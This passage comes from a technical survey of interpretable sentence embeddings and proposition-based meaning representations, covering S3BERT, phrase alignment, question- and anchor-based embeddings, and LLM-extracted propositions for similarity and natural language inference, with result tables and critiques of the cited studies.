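cos(e, e′) = Σₖ wₖ × cos(Fₖ, F′ₖ), where wₖ = (length of Fₖ × length of F′ₖ) / (length of e × length of e′)

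A reader therefore needs the weights as well as the similarities to see how much each part affects the score. If the negation blocks are short vectors, even a very low negation similarity hardly affects it. S3BERT gives "The man likes cheese" and "The man doesn't like cheese" a negation similarity of −0.30 and an overall score of 0.77. Opitz and Frank take this to mean that negation pulls the score down, but the score is only 0.03 lower than the 0.80 given by the original SBERT, which has no negation block.

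The consistency loss makes this likely, because it penalises S3BERT for departing from SBERT's score even when that score is poor. A block can therefore show a contradiction that has little effect on the overall score.

Even the role block misses the difference when roles are swapped. People rated the similarity between "A dog is teasing a monkey at the zoo" and the version with the dog and monkey swapped at 0.63. SBERT and S3BERT both give the pair 0.99, and the role blocks have a similarity of 0.96. The AMR graphs are less alike, with a Smatch score of about 0.71. The training data probably contained few role swaps, so the role block could approximate its metric fairly well from shared words alone.

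Fodor and colleagues' results on STS3k fit this explanation. On the adversarial pairs, many of which are role swaps, S3BERT's correlation with human ratings was 12.2, compared with 14.5 for the ordinary encoder SentBERT and 64.7 for VerbNet-CN.

S3BERT shows that developers can add readable blocks without losing benchmark accuracy, but the blocks explain less than an AMR metric does. In their own ratings, Opitz and Frank give S3BERT one star for explainability and Smatch and WWLK two each, because a reader can trace the two metrics' scores through the graphs.

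### Comparing predicates and arguments phrase by phrase

Another way to add structure is to keep the encoder and change how the program compares its output. Peng, Weir and Weeds (2022), in *Towards Structure-aware Paraphrase Identification with Phrase Alignment Using Sentence Encoders*, do this without any new training:

1. A semantic role labeller finds each predicate and its arguments.
2. The program joins the predicate to each argument, so "The dog bites the man" gives "the dog bites" and "bites the man".
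3. It averages the encoder's token vectors within each phrase.
4. It finds the one-to-one matching between the two sentences' phrases that has the highest total cosine, and averages the cosines of the matched phrases.

A grid accompanying the result shows how similar each phrase in one sentence is to each phrase in the other. For "The man bites the dog", the phrases are "the man bites" and "bites the dog", so a reader can see that neither has an exact match in the original. But the program drops the role labels, so the encoder has to recognise that "the man bitten", from the passive version, means the same as "bites the man" and not "the man bites".

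Peng and colleagues tested how well the method identifies whether two sentences are paraphrases. PAWS contains many pairs, taken from Quora questions and Wikipedia, that have nearly the same words in a different order. The scores are F-scores for the paraphrases, multiplied by 100.

| Encoder and comparison | PAWS, Quora | PAWS, Wikipedia | News | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT, whole sentences | 34.0 | 61.8 | 81.7 | 65.6 |
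| SBERT, phrases | 52.8 | 62.5 | 82.1 | 66.6 |
| SimCSE, whole sentences | 36.2 | 61.3 | 82.8 | 69.2 |
| SimCSE, phrases | 57.5 | 65.0 | 81.7 | 67.8 |

The gains are large on the Quora pairs and small or negative elsewhere. Even on the Quora pairs, SimCSE's accuracy rose only from 75.5% to 79.2%, and always answering "not a paraphrase" would get about 70%.

Much of the improvement comes from comparing parts of sentences, and choosing those parts by predicate-argument structure adds a smaller gain. When Peng and colleagues matched single tokens instead of phrases, SBERT and SimCSE still got about 70% of their gains on the Quora pairs. Phrases made of randomly chosen words did much worse than either single tokens or predicate-argument phrases.

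The phrase vectors also contain information from the rest of the sentence. If two sentences differ only in whether they name Harris or James, the vectors for "Harris announced" and "James announced" are very similar because their contexts are the same. Peng and colleagues therefore kept the matching but ran each matched phrase through the encoder again on its own. This raised SBERT's score on the Quora pairs from 52.8 to 65.4. It should also make the grid easier to trust, since each cosine then depends only on the two phrases shown.

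*Predicate-Argument Based Bi-Encoder for Paraphrase Identification* (Peng, Weir and colleagues, 2022) describes a related encoder that uses the phrases during training. It combines the phrase vectors in a weighted average and attaches the result to the ordinary sentence embedding, which adds only 3,840 parameters to a model with 109 million. After training on each dataset, the encoder had a higher F-score than the model without phrases on five of six. The score rose from 66.0 to 68.9 on the Quora pairs from PAWS and from 52.0 to 59.2 on a set of Twitter posts, but didn't improve on ordinary Quora questions. The output is again a single vector, so a reader can interpret little beyond the weight of each phrase.

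### Whether the parses cause the gains

A better score after adding a parser doesn't prove that the parser's structure helped. In *An Empirical Revisiting of Linguistic Knowledge Fusion in Language Understanding Tasks*, Yu and colleagues (2022) tested this by replacing the parses with uninformative ones, such as balanced trees that ignore the grammar of the sentence. On the tasks in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, models with the uninformative structures did as well as those with real parses, and sometimes better. Yu and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the extra layers that combine the structure with the text, because these let the model's features interact more.

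Peng and colleagues' encoders pass a similar test. In the trained version, phrases made of random words gave scores close to plain SBERT's on three datasets, while real predicate-argument phrases did better on all three. Both conditions used the same number of phrases, so the added components can't explain the difference.

It is less clear that S3BERT's blocks learned detailed structure. Opitz and Frank repeated the training with an older parser that scores more than 20 points lower on Smatch, and the blocks' match with their metrics fell by only 1 to 3 points. If the blocks had learned detailed structure, a much worse parser would probably have lowered the match more. They may rely mainly on cues that survive bad parsing, such as which words appear.

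### Answers to yes/no questions

Some newer embeddings are interpretable without a parser. QA-Emb, which Benara and colleagues introduced in 2024 to predict brain activity, uses a language model to write yes/no questions and answer them for each text. Each position in the embedding holds the answer to one question, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) developed a general-purpose version, CQG-MBQA, in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*. They grouped 6.8 million texts into 5,000 clusters with AnglE, a black-box encoder. For each cluster, they showed GPT-4o-mini six texts from the cluster and 36 from outside it, and asked for questions whose answer is "yes" only for the six. Removing weak and duplicate questions left 9,614.

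Asking a language model all these questions is expensive. Sun and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o-mini would cost about $245,000 to answer 10,000 questions about each of the 8.8 million passages in a search dataset. They instead trained small classifiers to predict the answers from each passage's AnglE embedding, which reduced the cost to $41.

The similarity score is easy to check. If one text has 500 "yes" answers, another has 720, and they share 450, the cosine is 450/√(500 × 720) = 0.75. Each shared "yes" adds the same amount to the score. But sentence pairs in the STS datasets share 449 "yes" answers on average, which is far too many for a person to read for each score.

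The answers come from black-box classifiers. They match GPT-4o-mini's answers 96% of the time, but always answering "no" would be correct about 88% of the time. About a quarter of the classifiers' "yes" answers differ from GPT-4o-mini's.

Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, try to reduce how much a person has to read. They divide the texts into clusters and then smaller clusters, and write questions at four levels, from general to specific. The program calculates similarity using the specific questions, then replaces each question with a "yes" for both texts with the more general question that answer most likely implies. Several specific questions can share a general one, so the list becomes shorter.

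The shorter list is less exact. For many pairs of levels, a language inference model classified just over two-thirds of the specific questions as implying their replacements. Some answers are also doubtful. For example, the search query "what level is blood pressure too low" got a "yes" for "Is the article likely to be used in academic settings or coursework?"

### Similarity to anchor texts

*LDIR* (Wang, Shen and Huang, 2025) uses example texts instead of questions. It selects up to 500 varied texts, called anchors, from the same collection of 6.8 million. Each number in the embedding is the cosine similarity between an existing encoder's embeddings of the new text and one anchor. For example, a title about named entity recognition has a similarity of 0.76 to an anchor on the same subject and 0.36 to one about antenna design.

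A reader can see which anchors a text resembles, but not why it resembles them. Wang and colleagues rate LDIR's interpretability as only medium for this reason, and Oda and colleagues add that people may interpret such numbers differently.

LDIR stays accurate largely because it preserves the original embedding in another form. Each cosine with an anchor is a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, divided by the embedding's norm. The small SBERT model produces only 384 numbers, so 500 sufficiently varied anchors could recover the direction of its embedding exactly.

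The table compares each method with the black-box encoder it uses. The STS scores are averages over the same seven datasets on which PropNet averages 39.1. The retrieval scores measure how well each method ranks relevant documents on six datasets, and a perfect score is 100.

| Method | Readable parts | STS | Encoder's STS | Retrieval | Encoder's retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-Emb, as rebuilt by Sun and colleagues | 10,654 questions | 65.2 | 85.9 (AnglE) | 17.2 | 56.2 |
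| CQG-MBQA | 9,614 questions | 77.6 | 85.9 (AnglE) | 30.0 | 56.2 |
| Hierarchical questions, level 4 | 13,914 questions | 79.3 | 85.9 (AnglE) | 31.6 | 56.2 |
| Hierarchical questions, level 3 | 3,462 questions | 78.8 | 85.9 (AnglE) | 27.3 | 56.2 |
| Hierarchical questions, level 2 | 861 questions | 74.3 | 85.9 (AnglE) | 16.7 | 56.2 |
| LDIR | 500 anchors | 82.8 | 85.9 (AnglE) | 46.7 | 56.2 |
| LDIR | 500 anchors | 78.6 | 80.0 (SBERT) | 43.2 | 48.3 |
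| LDIR | 500 anchors | 79.5 | 85.1 (ModernBERT) | 35.8 | 50.8 |

On similarity, the best question-based embedding scores about seven points below AnglE, and LDIR scores three points below AnglE. The hierarchy makes the embeddings easier to read but not more accurate, since they scored 79.3, the same as Oda and colleagues' rebuild of CQG-MBQA.

The drop in performance is larger on retrieval, where the question-based embeddings score lower than AnglE by nearly half or more. They also score below the 43.2 of BM25, an older method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. BM25 is easier to interpret than any of them, because the matching words explain its rankings.

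### Whether these features record roles

Questions could record who did what to whom. For example, "Does an animal bite a person?" would separate "The dog bites the man" from "The man bites the dog". But the published examples mostly concern topic and purpose, such as whether a text is related to personal health, probably because each question has to separate one of AnglE's clusters from other clusters, including its nearest neighbours. A sentence and its role-swapped version usually have very similar embeddings and would tend to fall in the same cluster, so separating the clusters doesn't require a question that distinguishes the two sentences.

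Adding the right questions by hand might not be enough. The classifiers' only input is the AnglE embedding, so they can answer a question about the biter only if the embedding contains that information in a form they can use.

Anchor similarities have a stricter limit. SBERT gives the dog and monkey sentences a cosine of 0.99. If both embeddings have length 1, the distance between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.99), or about 0.14, and the similarity to any anchor can't change by more than that. The 500 similarities would differ slightly, but a reader couldn't tell from them that two participants had changed places. Sun, Wang and Oda and their colleagues tested their methods on similarity, retrieval and clustering, none of which isolates role swaps.

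An embedding that a program can turn back into a sentence could show the roles more directly. In *Bridging Continuous and Discrete Spaces*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2023) trained InterSent to produce and decode such embeddings. It can also merge two embeddings and write a sentence that combines their content. It averages 77.2 on the seven STS datasets, compared with 78.9 for an ordinary encoder trained on the same data.

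The written sentence would say who bit whom, but a second neural network writes it and could swap the two. Huang and colleagues measured output quality with ROUGE, which counts the words and short word sequences that the output shares with a reference sentence. If InterSent wrote "The man bites the dog" when the reference was "The dog bites the man", the output would get a perfect score on the single-word version of ROUGE.

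## Propositions extracted by language models

PropNet's handwritten rules fail on wording that their author didn't anticipate. Instead of writing rules, a developer can now ask a language model for the propositions, with instructions in plain English and a few examples. But a reader can't follow how the model gets from a sentence to its propositions, so it matters more whether the propositions can be checked and are good enough to use.

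### GPT-4 as a role labeller

Fodor and colleagues used GPT-4 to assign VerbNet-CN's roles. Their prompt contained both sentences of a pair and asked for each sentence's main verb and seven roles. The table shows correlations with human ratings on STS3k, multiplied by 100.

| Source of the roles | Ordinary pairs | Adversarial pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labeller, with manual corrections | 65.2 | 64.7 | 67.2 |
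| GPT-4 | 68.5 | 62.7 | 67.3 |

The two versions' similarity scores have a correlation of 0.92. On short single-clause sentences, GPT-4 was therefore about as useful as a specialised labeller with human help. This doesn't show that GPT-4 assigned the roles correctly. Even the one worked example in the prompt is doubtful, because it labels "food" as the agent in a sentence about food that people and animals eat.

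GPT-4 was given both sentences at once, so it could label similar phrases consistently. With the original labeller, the researchers had to do this by hand. But the record of a sentence may then depend on the sentence it was paired with, and GPT-4 would need to label each sentence separately to produce independent records.

### Checking that a proposition belongs to its sentence

In *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, Li, Wu and Cui (2026) studied how to check a language model's propositions automatically. They used 6,093 Wikipedia sentences that three people had each divided into propositions. The main check was an entailment classifier, which estimates the probability that a proposition must be true if the sentence is true. It accepted propositions with a probability of at least 0.5.

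| Source of the proposition | Number tested | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence itself | 2,411 | 98.1% |
| Another sentence in the same document | 1,078 | 16.0% |
| An unrelated document | 1,078 | 10.5% |

Only the propositions in the first row should have passed, so the classifier was right in 92.8% of cases. Li and colleagues attribute most of its errors to propositions that are true in context. For example, the classifier accepted "Timothée Chalamet is an actor" for a sentence that begins "He began his acting career", although the sentence doesn't say who "he" is. Their figures only partly support this explanation. Definitions of this kind account for about 46 of the 285 wrong acceptances, while 113 involve unrelated documents, which context is unlikely to explain.

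The test is also easier than checking a language model's output, because the correct propositions consist of the sentence's own words and the wrong ones come from other sentences. A language model might make subtler mistakes, such as swapping the agent and patient or leaving out "not". The 92.8% doesn't show whether the classifier would reject "The man bites the dog" as a proposition from "The dog bites the man". Checking propositions one at a time also can't reveal that one is missing.

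Comparing embeddings would take less computation, but it didn't work. In a pilot with 48 sentences, the cosine between a sentence and a proposition was about 0.68 to 0.71 whether or not the proposition belonged to the sentence. The researchers also tried to reconstruct each sentence's embedding, scaled to length 1, as a weighted sum of its propositions' embeddings. They report that the remainder had a length of at least 0.94. This can't be true of the raw embeddings, because a single proposition with a cosine of 0.7 would reduce the remainder to √(1 − 0.7²), or about 0.71. The figure probably comes from rescaled embeddings, since rescaling can make nearly all vectors in a small sample look unrelated. The researchers retracted other results from the same pilot because of that problem.

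The entailment classifier is mDeBERTa, a neural network, although the paper calls it "symbolic", so the experiment compares two neural methods. The classifier processes the sentence and proposition together, so it can compare their words directly. The other method encodes them separately and takes the cosine of the two vectors, and the details needed for the comparison may have little effect on that cosine.

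### Predicting the number of propositions

If a program could predict how many propositions a sentence should have, it could warn a developer when a language model returns too few. But a prediction method can look good by measuring only length, because longer sentences usually have more propositions. On the test sentences, the number of tokens had a correlation of 0.81 with the human count, higher than the 0.735 between annotators.

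Li and colleagues controlled for length in two ways. First, they removed the part of the predicted and human counts that length could explain, and correlated what was left. Second, they took 2,341 pairs of sentences with the same number of tokens but different numbers of propositions, and measured how often a method gave the higher count to the sentence with more propositions (guessing would be right 50% of the time). For instance, "The old dog slept on the warm kitchen floor" and "The dog barked while the man ran and shouted" both have nine words, but the second describes three events.

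| Method | Correlation | Correlation after removing length | Same-length pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.81 | −0.04 | – |
| CPIDR, which counts ideas from parts of speech | 0.66 | −0.18 | 41.6% |
| Count of verbs and event nouns | 0.57 | −0.06 | 48.3% |
| Probe on MiniLM embeddings | 0.83 | 0.49 | 69.8% |
| Probe on Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.77 | 0.40 | 66.9% |
| Probe on Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.79 | 0.46 | 71.0% |

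A linear probe predicts the count from a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding, with weights fitted on 5,062 other sentences. All three probes capture information beyond sentence length, and the small MiniLM encoder from 2021 does about as well as the much larger Qwen3 model from 2025. The symbolic counts no longer help predict the count once length is controlled for. This suggests that rules that split sentences by counting verbs, as PropNet's do, may work poorly.

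However, the comparison favours the probes because, unlike the symbolic methods, they were trained on human counts. A formula trained on readable features, such as the numbers of verbs, conjunctions and commas, might also have passed the length test. CPIDR's below-chance result suggests it counts different things from the annotators, a mismatch that training could partly correct.

An embedding can therefore provide a quick, rough estimate of how many propositions a sentence has, though its cosine doesn't show which ones they are. The probe might return 4.2, but a developer looking for the missing proposition would still need the explicit propositions, which can be checked one by one.

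That estimate is least reliable for long sentences, where it would be most useful. In the longest tenth of the test sentences, the probes predicted 1.5 to 2.3 too few propositions on average. The probes may still be better than the verb count. A quality check flagged 48% of the annotators' own divisions as suspicious when it used the verb count, and 27% when it used the probe.

### Inference from triples alone

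Natural language inference (NLI) tests whether extracted propositions preserve enough meaning to reason with. Given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, a program decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Feng and Bikakis (2026), in *Learning Proposition-Level Links from Sentence-Level Supervision for Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, summarise earlier attempts with AMR. AMR4NLI (2023) compared the two sentences' graphs with measures that depend on direction, since "The dog bites the man" entails "A dog bites" but not the reverse. Studies from 2025 found that adding AMR to a model's input doesn't consistently help.

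Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, removed the text from the final decision altogether. Their system has four steps:

1. A language model splits each sentence into short propositions and replaces pronouns with the nouns they stand for.
2. A second language model converts the propositions into triples, using a fixed list of 28 relations. "The dog bites the man" becomes *dog CapableOf bite* and *man ReceivesAction bite*, and so does the passive version.
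3. The program adds facts from ConceptNet, such as *girl IsA child*.
4. A small language model reads only the triples and chooses one of the three answers.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same small model on the original sentences. SNLI pairs image captions with simple hypotheses. For ANLI, people wrote hypotheses to fool strong models, in three rounds of increasing difficulty. The table shows accuracy.

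| Test | Original text | Triples only | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 91.6% | 89.7% | 1.9 points |
| ANLI, round 1 | 70.4% | 56.5% | 13.9 points |
| ANLI, round 2 | 57.2% | 46.2% | 11.0 points |
| ANLI, round 3 | 55.3% | 46.3% | 9.0 points |

Triples preserve most of the information needed for SNLI, but SNLI may not require much. An earlier text classifier reached 67% accuracy on SNLI using only the hypothesis, because certain words tend to occur with certain labels. Some of those words could remain in the triples.

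Giving the model both text and triples raised its SNLI accuracy from 91.6% to 92.1%. Each figure comes from one training run, and three runs with triples alone varied by 1.2 points, so the gain could be due to chance. Removing the ConceptNet facts made no real difference on SNLI.

Training on another 600,000 sentence pairs didn't close the gap on ANLI and improved accuracy by only 0.6 points on average. Boufouss and colleagues conclude that the triples are the main problem. Triples can't easily express comparisons ("taller than"), beliefs or possibility, and "since 1953" gets the same relation as "in 1953". The limit of eight triples per proposition can also cut off details.

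Extraction errors add to these losses. The first language model got stuck in repetition loops on 7% of ANLI sentences. The program deletes duplicates and overlong propositions and keeps at most 16 per sentence, which may also remove real information. The researchers didn't measure how often real information is lost this way, or how often a pronoun is matched to the wrong noun, so they can't tell how much of the gap comes from the choice of relations and how much from mistakes in using them.

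The format can also fail to record who did what to whom. AMR gives each event its own variable, but these triples use the same word, "bite", for every biting event. "The dog bites the man and the cat bites the boy" would give the same four triples as "The dog bites the boy and the cat bites the man". Only the order of the triples might show who bit whom.

A reader can find some mistakes by inspection. In the researchers' own example, one proposition is "The girls are in a park", but this location isn't in any triple about the girls. One triple has the playing located in the park, which none of the propositions mentions. In early tests, the second language model also sometimes reversed agents and patients, so the researchers added rules to its prompt. Developers can therefore correct a black-box extractor to some extent, but they can't be sure it will follow a new rule.

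### Linking propositions and proving the answer

Feng and Bikakis replaced the final neural decision with logic. Their extractor uses a neural parser and fixed rules instead of a prompted language model. The parser produces AMR graphs, and the rules turn each graph into a logical formula made of short propositions, called atoms. "No cute dog chases a cat" has the atoms *cute dog* and *dog chase cat*, and its formula is true unless both atoms are true.

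A small neural network, the linker, then compares the atoms of the two sentences. For each hypothesis atom without an exact match, it can choose one premise atom that entails or contradicts it, or leave it unlinked. For example, it might link *dog runs* to *dog moves*. A logic solver then assumes that the premise and the links are true. The answer is entailment if the hypothesis must also be true, contradiction if it can't be true, and neutral otherwise.

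Nobody had labelled the correct links, so the linker learned from answers for whole sentences. During training, the solver tried different links, and the program favoured those that gave the right answer. The table compares the results with those of a text classifier that starts from the same neural network and an earlier system that chose links by fixed rules. MNLI covers several kinds of speech and writing, and its second test set uses kinds that don't appear in training.

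| Test | Original text | Learned links | Earlier fixed links |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.2% | 78.2% | 51.9% |
| MNLI, familiar kinds of text | 79.1% | 61.4% | 53.3% |
| MNLI, new kinds of text | 80.3% | 62.0% | 53.5% |
| SICK | 87.1% | 84.2% | 82.1% |

Learning the links helps a lot, but the structure still lowers accuracy by 3 to 18 points compared with plain text. It does add a proof that a reader can follow. In one MNLI example, the premise gives a credit union's interest as nine percent and the hypothesis gives it as one hundred percent, yet the system answered "entailment". The trace shows that the AMR graphs contain both numbers, but the atoms for both sentences are *percentage entity interest*, so the program treated them as identical. A developer could fix this by including the number in the atom.

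The linker wrongly marked *man speak* as entailing *man is silent*. A reader can spot and remove this link but can't tell why the network produced it. The system also can't combine two premise atoms to support one hypothesis atom, so it failed to infer that a man making music with a flute is playing the flute.

GPT-6 annotated 2,000 of the system's errors, and one of the researchers reviewed the annotations. In 66% of the errors, the atoms or formulas had lost or distorted some meaning, and in 63% at least one link was wrong, with many errors having both problems. The share with lost or distorted meaning was 36% on SICK but almost 90% on MNLI, which fits the much larger loss of accuracy on MNLI. A correct answer can also come from an incorrect proof, because different links can lead to the same answer.

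### Comparing arguments by their premises and conclusions

Heldring and Torres (2026), in *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis*, report a case in which extracted structure beats ordinary embeddings. A language model splits each argument into premises and a conclusion, and divides the conclusion further if it makes several claims. For each pair of clauses from two arguments, a language model then decides whether each clause entails the other. If both do, the clauses count as shared. The similarity is:

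½ × (shared premises / distinct premises) + ½ × (shared conclusions / distinct conclusions)

In one example, two arguments against compulsory vaccination have equivalent conclusions, which contributes 0.5 to their score. They also share one of two distinct premises, which adds 0.25, for a total of 0.75. A reader can trace this score to particular clauses and dispute it. For instance, counting the premise as shared means treating "violates personal convictions" as equivalent to a claim about the importance of bodily autonomy, though the two ideas are only related and neither strictly implies the other.

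The researchers calculated the similarities among 1,137 arguments about doping, vaccines and cryptocurrencies, and compressed them into embeddings of 100 numbers per argument. They then trained five kinds of classifier to separate arguments for and against. The F-scores were 84 to 88 with these embeddings, 78 to 87 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and 67 to 78 with SBERT. Combining the researchers' embeddings with OpenAI's gave the highest score, 89.

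This is moderate evidence that the structure helps. The lead over OpenAI's embeddings was only about one point with the best classifier, on a single test set of roughly 340 arguments. The researchers apparently also chose 100 numbers because that worked best on the test arguments. Their method also used a language model to compare clauses directly, an advantage the OpenAI embeddings didn't have. A fairer baseline would be to ask the same language model whether each argument was for or against.

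The researchers didn't measure how often the language model missed or invented a premise during extraction. Their proof that the similarity measure preserves all the logical content of an argument assumes that premises and conclusions were extracted correctly and that equivalent clauses are grouped in one fixed way. The main experiment grouped clauses separately for each pair of arguments, so a mathematical property needed to define the embeddings isn't guaranteed. A version that guarantees the property scored 83 to 85 and fell behind OpenAI's embeddings with two of the five classifiers.

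### Whether a black-box extractor rules out interpretability by design

A reader can check propositions extracted by a language model against the sentence, as with a neural parser's output. For the representation to be interpretable, the reader must also be able to follow how the program gets from the propositions to its result, and the systems differ in this respect.

| System | How it gets from the structure to a result | What a reader can follow |
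|---|---|---|
| VerbNet-CN with GPT-4's roles | Weighted average of role similarities | Everything except the word vectors |
| Triples (Boufouss and colleagues) | Neural classifier | Only the classifier's input |
| Linked atoms (Feng and Bikakis) | Neural linker, then a logic solver | The proof, but not the choice of links |
| Arguments (Heldring and Torres) | Language model compares clauses, then a formula | The similarity score, but not each comparison or the 100 numbers |

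VerbNet-CN with GPT-4's roles can reasonably be called interpretable by design, down to the level of words, and the linked atoms come close. Boufouss and colleagues also use the term for their system, but this is an overstatement. They correctly argue that every prediction depends on a short list of triples, which makes errors easier to find. In their example about the girls in the park, they say the answer depends on the ConceptNet facts that girls are children and that parks are outdoors. But the system does just as well on SNLI without such facts, so the classifier may already have learned them. The list therefore doesn't show which of the available triples the classifier used.

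Even when the reasoning is readable, someone has to check that the propositions were extracted correctly. A person can do this for one disputed answer, but not for the 889,944 different propositions extracted from SNLI's training data. An entailment classifier could flag suspicious ones, but its own mistakes would need checking too. Boufouss and colleagues have proposed, but not yet run, a direct test of whether the structure helps people, in which annotators would try to repair wrong predictions by editing the triples.
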